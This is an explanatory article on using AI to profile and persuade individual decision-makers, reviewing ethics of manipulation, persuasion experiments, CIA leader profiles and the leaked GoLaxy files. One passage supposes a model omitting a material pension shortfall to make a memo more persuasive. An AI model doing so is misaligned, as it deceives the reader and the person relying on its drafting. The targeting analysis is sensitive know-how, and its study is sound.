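# AI-tailored persuasion of specific individuals such as directors and officials

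## What it means to persuade one known decision-maker

Single-target persuasion is an attempt to change the belief or decision of one named person, chosen for the power they hold. The target might be a company director, a regulator or a legislator. Lobbyists and lawyers have long done this, and the good ones research their target first. AI language models can now do much of this research. They can read a person's public statements and emails, infer what that person values and draft an approach to match.

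In an invented case, an executive wants his company to buy a smaller rival whose pension fund has a large shortfall. Four of the nine directors have decided to vote for the purchase and four against, so the ninth, a retired bank examiner, will settle it. The executive gives an AI model ten years of her speeches, her votes on this board and two earlier ones, and every email she has sent him, and asks for a plan to win her over. The model returns a profile, meaning the collected facts and inferences about one person. She has opposed two acquisitions, both times because of the borrowing involved. Her speeches often discuss what companies owe their pensioners. She answers emails that open with the risks but ignores those that open with a vision.

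Most research on AI and persuasion is about persuading groups rather than one known decision-maker. It deals with mass persuasion, which tries to shift the average opinion or behaviour of a large group, or with microtargeting, which sends different messages to different groups according to data about them.

| | Mass persuasion | Microtargeting | Single-target persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | A whole public | Many groups, some of them small | One named person |
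| Effort per target | Almost none | Little: each version goes to many people | Hours or weeks |
| Kind of data | Polls | Age, location, clicks, inferred traits | Her own speeches, votes, letters and relationships |
| Success | The average moves | The average response in each group rises | One decision goes the persuader's way |

The most important difference between mass advertising and persuading one decision-maker is the consequence of failure. An advertiser who fails to persuade nine people in ten may still have a good campaign. An executive who needs to persuade one particular director cannot make up the loss elsewhere if his approach annoys her.

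AI has most changed the effort needed to tailor a message. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Jacob Teeny, a marketing professor who has studied personalized persuasion with Sandra Matz, describes an "industrialization of influence" in which a company could give each person a message as closely fitted as one from a salesman who knew everything about them. This changes less for a director than it seems to, because a company with a merger at stake could always pay an analyst to spend a week studying the swing vote. It matters more for people further down, such as a deputy official or committee member, who previously weren't important enough to justify a week of preparation.

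### What "AI-tailored" runs together

The phrase covers three separate jobs, and evidence about one of them is poor evidence about the others.

Choosing content from a profile happens before anyone speaks. Even this has more than one form. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, draw on an older taxonomy that separates contextualization, which puts a message into a setting familiar to the recipient, from content matching, which addresses the things that drive that person's behaviour. A memo that explained the merger with analogies from bank examination would be contextualization. A memo that answered the director's objection to borrowing would be content matching. A test of the analogies could fail completely and leave the value of the answer unknown. (Most tests so far find that tailoring of one kind or another adds little on average.)

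An AI system can adapt to a person during a conversation without having a profile of her. If the director questions a chatbot that has the deal documents, it can respond to her objections as she raises them. Teeny thinks people find this kind of adjustment hard even one to one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) traces AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders mainly to how much information it delivers per conversation, which requires no knowledge of the listener.

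The persuader also has to reach her. The executive can do this easily because she opens his emails and meets with him in person once a month, but a stranger with a far better model might never get past her assistant. Technology sometimes helps with access. In 2018, computer scientists Irfan Faizullabhoy and Aleksandra Korolova showed that an advertiser could get around Facebook's rules against overly narrow targeting and show an ad to a single person. But getting an ad onto her phone is much less than getting her to listen to an argument.

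### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and bribery

Whether the executive does anything wrong depends on what he sends. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), a law-journal article that draws on moral philosophy, describes two ways to influence a person's decision, by changing her options or by changing how she understands them. Persuasion, in the article's narrow sense, means doing either one openly. In the article's example, a car-dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late can argue that summer shoppers come in the evening, or she can offer overtime pay, and the staff can weigh either and refuse. If she threatens their jobs and leaves them no acceptable alternative, she coerces them. People who are coerced lose their choice but fully understand what is happening.

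Manipulation interferes with that understanding. Susser and colleagues define it as covertly influencing another person's decision-making, usually by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. A manipulator can use deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief, but can also use true statements.

Researchers who test AI models draw roughly the same distinctions but use the words differently. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call any influence on belief or behaviour "persuasion" and treat manipulation as the harmful subset that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. A persuasive effect measured in an experiment may therefore come from honest argument, manipulation or both, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge about their own measure.

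Bribery is hard to classify under these schemes. If the executive offers the director a well-paid consultancy in return for her vote, she can refuse, and nothing about the offer is hidden from her. Under the definitions in *Online Manipulation*, the offer seems to be an ordinary incentive, like overtime pay. But a salesman who works overtime is selling his own time, while the director holds her vote on behalf of the company. The bribe wrongs the people she serves, and an account that considers only what happens in the target's mind will leave that out.

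Four versions of the approach put the definitions to work.

**An accurate memo, ordered by what she cares about.** Every statement is true, the memo includes the pension shortfall, and the AI has put borrowing and pensions ahead of market share. This is about as close to rational persuasion as advocacy gets, though accurate information can still be used to manipulate. Susser and colleagues imagine that you plan to spend an evening drinking, though you agree that you should not. Your friends find out and, knowing that you worry about gaining weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read them and decide not to drink. You agree that this is the better choice, but on this account your friends have still manipulated you, because you did not know about their plan. The director does know who wrote the memo and what he wants, and she would expect him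 to lead with her concerns. She might not expect him to have identified those concerns by running ten years of her speeches and all her emails to him through a model.

The executive could reply that every memo has to begin with something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) answers this kind of defence by comparing it to a packed subway train, where some bumping is inevitable but nobody is entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Disclosure is a better defence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalized decision support, recommends that a system show which outcome it advocates, whose objective that outcome serves and how personal information changed the case it makes. It rejects a general notice of personalization as too vague. The executive could meet that standard with two sentences at the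 top of the memo.

If the executive leaves the pension shortfall out of the same memo, a fact-checker would still find nothing false in it. Yet the memo works only because the director does not know what is missing, which makes it manipulation on the hidden-influence view. Other accounts in the Stanford entry reach the same conclusion for different reasons. For the philosopher Massimo Renzo, for example, manipulation consists in deliberately interfering with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons. If the director takes the omission to mean that the pension fund is sound, the executive has also deceived her.

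The profile is most harmful when the executive uses it to decide what to leave out. Someone who knew nothing about the director would have to guess which fact to bury, but the executive can choose it using the same profile that helped him decide what to put first. Susser and colleagues hold that targeting makes manipulation more effective and more worrying, though it is not part of their definition of manipulation.

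Suppose the memo is presented as the work of a former colleague whose judgement the decision-maker trusts. This is plain deception, even if the contents are complete and accurate, because it gives her a false belief about the source. She will then give the arguments more weight and more benefit of the doubt than if she knew they came from the executive.

The executive hints that he knows something about her private life that she has kept from the board. If the threat leaves her no acceptable way to vote against him, it is coercion. A hint she could withstand is harder to classify. Susser and colleagues hold that open influence cannot be manipulation. On their view, a person who recognizes a guilt trip and gives in has either faced something irresistible or been "moved by bad reasons". That puts a mild blackmailer uncomfortably close to the manager who offers overtime pay. The Stanford entry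 raises the objection that people call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation even though they are obvious to their targets. It also describes a rival family of theories in which manipulation includes pressure that falls short of coercion. For powerful targets, the broader usage seems better because it counts the hint as manipulation whether or not she gives in. The executive would choose a hint over a threat because he can later deny having meant anything by it.

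When software drafts the memo, it is also hard to say who intended to hide the influence, which Susser and colleagues require for manipulation. The executive may have asked only for the strongest possible memo, and the model may have dropped the pension shortfall because the memo was stronger without it. The Stanford entry sets out several responses. One could drop the requirement of intent, or hold that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk defines manipulation by a lack of concern for whether an influence reveals reasons to the target, and Marcia Baron thinks recklessness about the means can be enough. On either of these last two views, an executive who forwards the memo without checking what it omits has manipulated the director without intending to.

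### How to read a persuasion experiment

Nearly all the evidence on what AI persuasion can do comes from experiments on samples of the public. In these experiments, researchers randomly assign people either to talk to the AI or to join a control group that does something else. This makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, so a gap between them at the end is due to either talking to the AI or luck.

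Suppose 45% of the people who talked to the AI end up backing a policy, against 40% of the control group. The estimated effect is 5 percentage points, but how much of that could be luck depends on the size of the groups. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 11 points. (If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.) This interval includes zero, so the AI may have had no effect. With 5,000 people in each group, the interval narrows to about 3 to 7 points.

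The 5 points are also an average difference between treated and untreated people. On a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, an average shift of 5 could mean that everyone moved by 5 points, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

Akbulut and colleagues ran this design with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided flip cards, while the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model instructed to push one side. The comparison shows what a conversation adds to slanted reading, and the effect would presumably be larger against a group that read nothing. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect; the earlier example of 45% against 40% would be about 1.23.

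The researchers also measured belief and action separately, and a change in one did not always come with a change in the other. On public policy, the AI changed more beliefs than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but the groups did not differ significantly in willingness to donate part of a bonus payment. On supplements, it changed beliefs without a detectable effect on either of the actions measured. Compliance, which means doing one requested thing such as clicking, replying or approving, can also happen without a change of mind.

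An experiment on tailoring needs a stricter comparison, with an AI that makes the same case without tailoring it. Yazan and colleagues ran such an experiment with 407 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional city, a flood barrier and a risk budget that experts had recommended, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. They were randomly assigned to four groups, and the assistant used the same counterarguments in each. It explained them through the participant's own job, studies or hobbies in one group, used a warm tone in another, did both in a third and did neither in the fourth.

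The plain version worked best. Tailoring without warmth reduced the assistant's effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The standard error was 3.3, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 13.6 points and narrowly excludes zero. In the plain group, more than half of the participants lost confidence in the experts, but up to 30% gained some.

The four groups' decisions, however, did not differ detectably. In each group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Every group talked to the assistant, so the experiment cannot show how many would have switched anyway when asked again.

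## What a profile can tell an AI about one person

Governments profiled individual leaders by hand long before language models existed. The best-known case is the CIA's profiling of Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel for US President Jimmy Carter, who negotiated with them for thirteen days at the Camp David summit in September 1978. Jerrold Post, the psychiatrist who founded the CIA's centre for analysing leaders' personalities, described the work in *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* (1979), an article in the agency's in-house journal.

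Carter visited the CIA that August and told its analysts he wanted to be "steeped in the personalities of Begin and Sadat". Stansfield Turner, the agency's director, sent him the profiles on 24 August, less than two weeks before the summit opened, with a short cover note, *Personality Profiles of Sadat and Begin* (1978). The analysts could work this fast because they had already studied both men in 1977.

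Carter took three papers with him. The profile of Begin warned that he was becoming more rigid and more inclined to oppose whatever was proposed to him. "Sadat's Nobel Prize Complex" described Sadat as increasingly absorbed by his place in history and noted that this gave a negotiator leverage. The third paper compared how the two men thought. Sadat hated detail, while Begin insisted on precision and legal exactness.

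The analysts learned about Sadat mainly from people who had dealt with him in person, including veterans of Henry Kissinger's shuttle diplomacy. Post considered these interviews the richest source, because official cables covered the politics of the day but not how a leader argued or what made him give way. Few American officials knew Begin, so the analysts relied on his two autobiographical books. In one passage, Begin argues with his Russian jailers about the details of the Soviet legal code. The analysts also noticed that Sadat had begun to use the word "I" far more often in his public statements, the kind of pattern that software can now find in seconds.

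Carter praised the profiles' accuracy afterwards, saying he "wouldn't change a word", but an accurate profile can still make no difference to a negotiation. Some of the advice was also not new. According to the 1977 study of Sadat, he would concede tactical points if someone persuaded him that his larger goals were safe. Kissinger had already been appealing to those goals to get past technical deadlocks, and the analysts learned this partly by interviewing people who had watched him do it.

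The two leaders also had reasons to settle, or not to, that were unrelated to how anyone approached them. In the CIA's *President Carter and the Role of Intelligence in the Camp David Accords* (2013), the agency historian Matthew Penney cites a 1977 estimate that Sadat needed progress in the talks to shore up his standing at home and distract Egyptians from a failing economy. Begin's domestic position gave him little reason to return with an agreement. Penney considers Carter's commitment the most important factor. The intelligence documents may have most clearly influenced Carter himself. According to Egypt Independent, he said in 2013 that the documents as a whole had convinced him that American expectations were too low and that he should hold out for a full treaty.

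A former colleague similarly writes in a Brookings tribute, *Jerrold Post, one of the CIA's truly great innovators*, that Post's insights "directly impacted" the president, but he doesn't claim that they moved Sadat or Begin. Post wrote that most leadership decisions are "multiply determined", and that personality counts most in unstructured talks between leaders from different cultures. A board vote on a merger has an agenda, lawyers and a set of legal duties, so even someone who believes the Camp David profiles were useful should expect less from a profile of a director.

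### Collecting the record

Profiling by hand was slow, and CIA analysts had to guess whom they would be asked about. In April 1977 Carter read the study of Sadat on a Friday and asked for a similar one by Monday on Shimon Peres, whom most people expected to be Israel's next prime minister. The CIA had nothing ready, and its analysts were still working on the first draft when Begin unexpectedly won the election. A language model could probably have produced a readable profile of Peres by Monday, but the CIA would still have needed a new one for Begin.

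How much material a model can gather depends heavily on the target's job.

| Target | What an outsider can find | What usually stays private | How the record misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Votes, speeches, interviews, campaign donors | Bargains with party leaders and colleagues | Party discipline can look like conviction |
| Regulator | Decisions, testimony, published dissents | Drafts, staff advice, internal argument | The law or the staff may have settled the outcome |
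| Company director | Career history, other board seats, shareholdings, a few speeches | What she argued in the boardroom and how she voted | There is too little to tell her views from the board's |

A legislator leaves by far the largest public record, but much of it is a poor guide to her own views. Aides write her speeches for audiences whose votes she needs, and she may vote for a bill she dislikes in exchange for help with another. The most informative items are probably those that carried some political risk, such as a vote against her own party. A regulator's published dissent is also informative, because she chose to state her own position when she could have joined the majority.

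Data brokers add personal details. In 2024 the data-privacy company Incogni found information on 329 of 437 House members, including non-voting delegates, for sale on people-search sites (The Washington Times, 2024). Incogni has a commercial interest in finding exposure, though it counted only matches it could verify as at least 75% accurate. These sites mostly sell addresses, phone numbers and property records. That information may help someone reach or frighten a member, but it gives very little indication of which argument the member would accept.

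For a company director, nearly the reverse is true. Public filings show where she has worked and what shares she owns, but minutes tend to record what a board decided and not who said what. The useful material is inside the company, in emails, board papers and the memories of people who have argued with her. The executive in the merger example has her emails and voting record only because of his position in the company. An outsider with the same model would have to work from a biography and a few conference speeches.

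Collecting data about a person can also bring in facts about somebody else. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring* (Rhea et al., 2022) reports an audit of Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial products that claim to read a job applicant's personality from a résumé or online profile. The audit found that Humantic AI persistently linked applicants to outside data, often incorrectly. A mistake like this does more damage when the target has a thin record. Mistakenly adding one stranger's article to a senator's thousand speeches changes little, but if a director has only four speeches, the article becomes a fifth of the material in her profile.

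### From writing to personality

Language models are good at guessing basic facts about the author of a text. In *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023), models read Reddit users' posts and guessed attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. This is alarming for someone who posts anonymously, but it matters much less for a senator, whose age, home town and salary are public. A persuader would rather know traits that no public page lists, such as whether she is anxious or how much she minds conflict, and models are much worse at guessing these.

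Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To test a model, researchers give people a personality questionnaire, have the model score the same people's traits from something they wrote or said, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the model's scores are no better than random.

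Peters and Matz (2024) found correlations of roughly 0.3 using an earlier generation of models. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews this literature and lists correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, but criticizes several of the studies for not reporting how the traits were distributed among their subjects. This matters most for studies that only sort people into "high" and "low". If 70% of a sample score high on openness, a program that calls everyone "high" will be right 70% of the time without reading any text. One system in the review was right between 50% and 60% of the time on a standard set of student essays, which is close to chance for an evenly split sample.

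Results get worse with ordinary speech. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) used recorded interviews with 518 adults. (Its breakdown by sex adds up to 553, without explanation.) Each person talked for about 15 minutes about daily life, difficult experiences and how they handled their emotions, and filled in a short Big Five questionnaire. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, to score the transcripts directly, trained other models on the task, and fitted a simple statistical model to numerical summaries of the text.

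No method reached a correlation of 0.26 on any trait. GPT-4.1 Mini did best on conscientiousness, at 0.25, and scored only 0.13 on agreeableness. Asking it to reason step by step before scoring hardly helped.

A correlation of 0.25 is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into a bet about one person. Suppose the model says that the director is more conscientious than the average person. If both sets of scores follow the usual bell curve, the chance that the questionnaire agrees is

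1/2 + arcsin(0.25)/π ≈ 58%,

where a coin would get 50%. At a correlation of 0.5, the top of the range in the earlier literature, the figure is 67%. Even if the model did as well on all five traits as it did on its best one, and the traits were independent, it would place her on the correct side of average on all five only about 7% of the time. Yet its written profile would probably describe all five with the same confidence.

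These numbers may be too pessimistic. The questionnaire, the BFI-10, has only two questions per trait, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the questionnaire rather than in the model. The models were small ones from 2025 or earlier, and a current frontier model might do better. The executive also has ten years of the director's writing, which is far more than 15 minutes of talk. But *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) points out that earlier, more favourable results came largely from artificial or crowd-labelled data. Also, nobody in these studies was a public figure whose words had passed through a press office.

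Rhea and colleagues tested whether two personality software products gave the same person the same score twice, and often they did not. Crystal, one of the products, frequently returned different personality scores for the same résumé depending on whether it was submitted as a PDF or as plain text. Changing the file format doesn't change the applicant's personality, so at least one of the two scores must be wrong. The auditors concluded that neither product was a valid test.

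The audit is from 2022, and both products may have improved since. But a buyer can still use its method as a cheap check on any claim that software can infer a director's personality. The buyer can submit the same material in two formats, or submit two halves of the director's speeches separately, and compare the answers. If the answers conflict, the claim fails, however high the accuracy figure the seller quotes. Matching answers don't show that the product is accurate, because it may be making the same mistake each time.

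It may be better to look for a person's concerns and behavior than for their personality. The executive can use the director's objections to borrowing and her interest in pensions without deciding whether she is neurotic, and he can check both against the record. Much of what made the Camp David papers usable was information of this kind. For example, "Begin wants exact wording" describes how he negotiates, and anyone who had dealt with him could confirm or deny it.

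### Working out who matters to her

A profile usually includes the target's allies, former colleagues, donors and the people whose calls she returns. Software can map these relationships from co-signed letters, shared boards and meeting calendars. States can build much more detailed profiles. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) analyses leaked files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that makes internet-censorship equipment. The files describe a system designed to combine each citizen's internet traffic, location and social connections into a single profile. The company was exploring whether language models could use such data to predict what people would do. Benson and Goldstein warn that the predictions may be weaker than the designers hope.

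Contact with a leader is often mistaken for influence over him. A map based on meetings would have put Sadat's many senior advisers close to the centre. The CIA's study found that he often overrode their objections, and a leadership profile in the CIA's 2013 collection noted that his foreign-affairs advisers were not always sure what he had in mind and had to refer major decisions back to him. Someone who spent weeks winning over those advisers would have gained little.

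Relationships also change. By the summer of 1978, Post's team believed that Sadat's inner circle had shrunk to people who supported his optimism. A map of his relationships from the year before would have been out of date by the time Carter needed it. Some of the most important relationships leave no trace. The director may give great weight to the opinion of a retired colleague whom she meets for lunch twice a year and never emails.

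### Predicting what will persuade her

Everything so far describes the target, but the persuader needs to predict how she will respond to a message she hasn't yet seen. This is harder, and the correlations above don't measure it. A model could score her personality perfectly and still fail to predict whether she would rather read a page of figures or hear from a pensioner.

A long record may not help much, because even ten years of documents contain very few decisions about acquisitions. In the merger example, the model inferred that the director dislikes borrowing from her votes against two deals. But perhaps both deals were also overpriced, or the same chief executive proposed them and she didn't trust him. Two votes are too few to tell which explanation is right. Her replies to emails that open with risks are also ambiguous. The executive may open that way only when something urgent has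 happened, in which case she is responding to the urgency.

Her own explanations help, if they are honest. If she said at the time that she opposed both deals because of the debt, that is better evidence than any inference from her prose style. The executive could also ask her what would make this deal acceptable, which takes less work than building a profile and is probably more accurate.

A persuader could also have a model play the target and rehearse arguments on it. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4 the personality scores of real people and had it complete questionnaires in their place. Its answers correlated with theirs at above 0.90, but it was largely giving back the information it had received. Its answers were also more consistent than those of the people it imitated. A simulated director may therefore be more consistent than the real one, who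 can worry about debt and still vote for a highly leveraged deal because she likes the chairman.

People also behave differently in new roles. When Begin took office, he had spent nearly three decades in opposition, and the CIA's first study of him left open whether he could compromise and build a consensus. Studying more of his opposition speeches could not have settled that. The director's years as a bank examiner have the same limitation, because an examiner looks for what is wrong with a loan and a director sometimes has to approve one.

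### What a wrong profile costs

Tailoring a message to an inaccurate profile is a risk for the persuader only if it makes the message less effective. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested whether it does in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant read six short social-media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some were generic, some fitted the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some fitted a very different reader. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post aimed at young, left-leaning women who were not religious. Participants rated the posts and could donate part of a ten-cent bonus.

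In both experiments, people rated the mismatched AI posts as less persuasive than the generic AI posts and were less likely to press "like" on the mismatched ones. In the second experiment, the mismatched posts averaged 4.55 on a seven-point scale and the generic ones 4.94. A mismatch made no significant difference to the persuasiveness ratings of human-written posts. Perhaps the AI followed the tailoring instructions more thoroughly than the human writers did, which made its mismatches more obvious, but the experiments did not test this.

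The evidence about money is weaker. Caffier and colleagues report that mismatched posts raised less in the first experiment. In a reanalysis limited to people who had donated something, mismatched posts received a share 3.8 percentage points smaller than matched ones (95% interval 0.3 to 7.3), but the overall effect of personalization narrowly missed statistical significance. In the second experiment, mismatched posts did about as well as generic ones, with readers giving an average of 11.0% of their bonus to a mismatched post and 11.1% to a generic one.

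These mismatches were also about as bad as possible, since the researchers reversed nearly everything they knew about the reader. A real profile is more likely to be only partly wrong. The posts also addressed demographic groups, so the experiments didn't directly test a profile that misjudges one known person.

Still, the possibility of a penalty changes the calculation. Suppose that the executive tailors his memo to a trait that the model identifies correctly 58% of the time. He comes out ahead of a plain memo only if

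0.58 × gain > 0.42 × loss,

which means that the gain from a correct guess, which most tests find to be small, has to be more than about 72% of the loss from a wrong one. Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to use generic appeals when they doubt their data. That seems like good advice for the executive too, at least where personality is concerned. His knowledge that the director worries about borrowing is a different matter, because the evidence for it is much better than 58%.

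### GoLaxy

The most detailed public evidence of an attempt to build this kind of system for political targets concerns GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. In April 2025 a security researcher sent Vanderbilt University in Tennessee a cache of the company's internal documents, nearly all in Mandarin. Brett Goldstein, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, and Brett Benson, a political scientist, analysed them. The cache runs to 399 pages, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The university has been publishing it in stages, according to its article *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action*. Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents* presents it as an archive that others can examine. Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), a report for the German Marshall Fund, describes it as an unusually detailed view of such a company.

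GoLaxy's profiles of Americans received the most attention. They covered at least 117 sitting members of Congress and more than 2,000 other political figures and opinion leaders, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025). GoLaxy also appeared to be tracking journalists and thousands of right-wing influencers. The Record reports that all 117 members of Congress were Republicans, which Defense One does not mention.

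The researchers understood GoLaxy to claim that it could collect social media posts, turn them into psychological profiles, and use generative AI, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, to run fake personas that could engage a target and adapt to the replies. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* adds that the company's system mapped networks. Goldstein told The Record that ten years ago he would have sorted people into clusters using 10 or 20 variables, such as region, race and income. He said the new personas are "in theory, tailored to the individual".

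The words "in theory" matter because much of this comes from a company describing its own abilities, and companies that sell influence have a strong reason to exaggerate it. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare*, most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. Some may therefore describe plans or older technology. The article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, also says the documents leave unclear how well the company's campaigns worked and whether its technology can do everything the company promises.

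GoLaxy rejects the whole account. It told The New York Times that its products rely mainly on open-source data, "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials", though a company could gather data on everyone prominent in American politics without "specially" targeting officials. It also denied building bot networks or psychological profiles, and says it is not affiliated with any government agency, although the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, founded it (The Wire China, *GoLaxy in the News*, 2025). Goldstein says he watched pages disappear from GoLaxy's website, including a section on its government relationships, after the newspaper asked for comment. The deletions look bad for the company, but they don't show that the product works.

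The evidence does not establish that such profiles have been used to persuade the people they describe. The researchers believe that GoLaxy ran campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but those aimed to shape public opinion, so they were mass persuasion even if the personas adapted to each person they interacted with. Observers had not seen a direct campaign in the United States when Firstpost's *China's new AI threat* summarized the findings. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told reporters that AI can certainly add to influence operations but it "remains unclear whether it increases their impact".

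Nobody has produced evidence that GoLaxy changed any of the 117 lawmakers' votes, speeches or opinions, or even that one of its personas contacted them. A secret operation might leave little evidence, so this doesn't prove that nothing happened. But a file on a member of Congress costs very little to make, and lobbyists, journalists and foreign embassies have kept such files for decades. To show that GoLaxy's files were effective, an investigator would have to find a lawmaker whom a persona had approached, establish what she thought beforehand, and rule out party leaders, donors and events as the cause of any change.

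## How much tailoring adds: gains and null results

A profile is worth building only if a message based on it persuades better than one written without it. The experiments seem to contradict each other. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a few facts about the people it was debating. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. Two months later, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported that tailoring added less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

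The 64.4% figure comes from comparing an AI that had personal facts with humans who had none. A test of tailoring has to compare an AI that had personal facts with an AI that didn't, which is how the half-point figure was measured.

### The debates with GPT-4

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 people for online debates of about ten minutes on issues such as school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. They assigned sides at random, so many people had to defend a view they did not hold. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

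People who debated GPT-4 with access to these facts had 81.2% higher odds of ending in greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without access to them (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). The 64.4% figure is the same result, with odds of 1.812 to 1 converted to a probability (1.812/2.812). Because the two groups differed in both the opponent and the opponent's access to the facts, this result does not measure the gain from tailoring alone. Caffier and colleagues nevertheless list the experiment among those in which people found tailored content more persuasive than generic content.

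Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of tailoring. The odds were 48.7% higher with the facts, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. In the same terms as the 64.4% figure, tailored GPT-4 would beat untailored GPT-4 about 60% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 69%.

The original article gave this difference a P value of 0.04, meaning a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time if the facts made no difference. It therefore claimed that tailored GPT-4 strongly outperformed the untailored version. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) traced the P value to a calculation error, raised it to 0.07 and withdrew the claim. The change crosses the conventional threshold of 0.05 but hardly affects the strength of the evidence, which was already weak. The best single estimate is still a sizeable gain, but it rests on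 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 groups.

Two other results make the gain harder to believe. Human debaters got no detectable benefit from the same facts, and their odds were 15.7% lower with them than without (interval −42.2% to +23.0%). GPT-4's arguments also had almost the same style whether or not GPT-4 had the facts, as measured by text-analysis software. But software that counts pronouns and emotional words could easily miss a well-chosen example.

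On the topics with the strongest opinions, the advantage of tailored GPT-4 over humans was 64.2%, not far below the overall figure. It wasn't statistically significant (interval −14.7% to +216.1%) because each group held only 50 debates on those topics. These data don't support the conclusion Yazan and colleagues draw from the experiment, that tailoring works on weak and moderate opinions but fails on strong ones.

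### Tailored, mismatched and generic messages

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports the other prominent gain, which comes from tailoring messages to personality. In the first experiment, GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote pairs of iPhone adverts, with one advert suited to people high in a Big Five trait and the other to people low in it. The researchers asked 120 people which advert they found more effective, on an 11-point scale, and then gave them a personality questionnaire.

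Someone one standard deviation above average in extraversion leaned towards the advert for extraverts by 0.40 standard deviations. The figures for openness and conscientiousness were 0.36 and 0.29, and agreeableness showed no effect. When the researchers repeated the test with 471 people, the three effects shrank to 0.29, 0.16 and 0.20 respectively. Telling some participants that an AI had aimed the adverts at different personalities made no detectable difference.

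But neither of these two experiments showed anyone an ordinary iPhone advert. An extravert chose between an advert for extraverts and one for introverts. If she preferred the first, it may have been unusually good, or the second may have put her off. A real persuader could also write one good advert for everybody.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested three kinds of message on an online sample that leaned liberal. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four political issues. It tailored some to between one and nine of the reader's demographic and political attributes, tailored others to attributes the reader didn't have, and kept the rest generic. The table shows the effect of each kind in percentage points, compared with a control group.

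| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to someone else | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On NATO, the generic message did better than both the message that fitted the reader and the one that did not. The first two columns alone would make tailoring look very effective on this issue, because the fitted message did almost six times as well as the mismatched one. On average, the tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than the generic ones, a gap that chance could explain (P = 0.226). The 95% interval for the difference (tailored minus generic), calculated from that P value, is about −3.6 to +0.8 points. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a small benefit from tailoring, but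 a large one is hard to reconcile with it.

Many of the positive results share this weakness. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), 440 people, and then another 804, rated real political adverts from Facebook. They found an advert slightly more persuasive when its appeal to openness was close to their own openness score. This study also compares better matches with worse ones.

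Yazan and colleagues describe experiments by Lin and colleagues that show how an untailored comparison group can change a finding about tailoring. In the first three experiments, the chatbot tailored its answers to every participant's stated political preferences, and a later analysis identified tailoring as its most effective strategy. The fourth experiment added a group that received untailored answers, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

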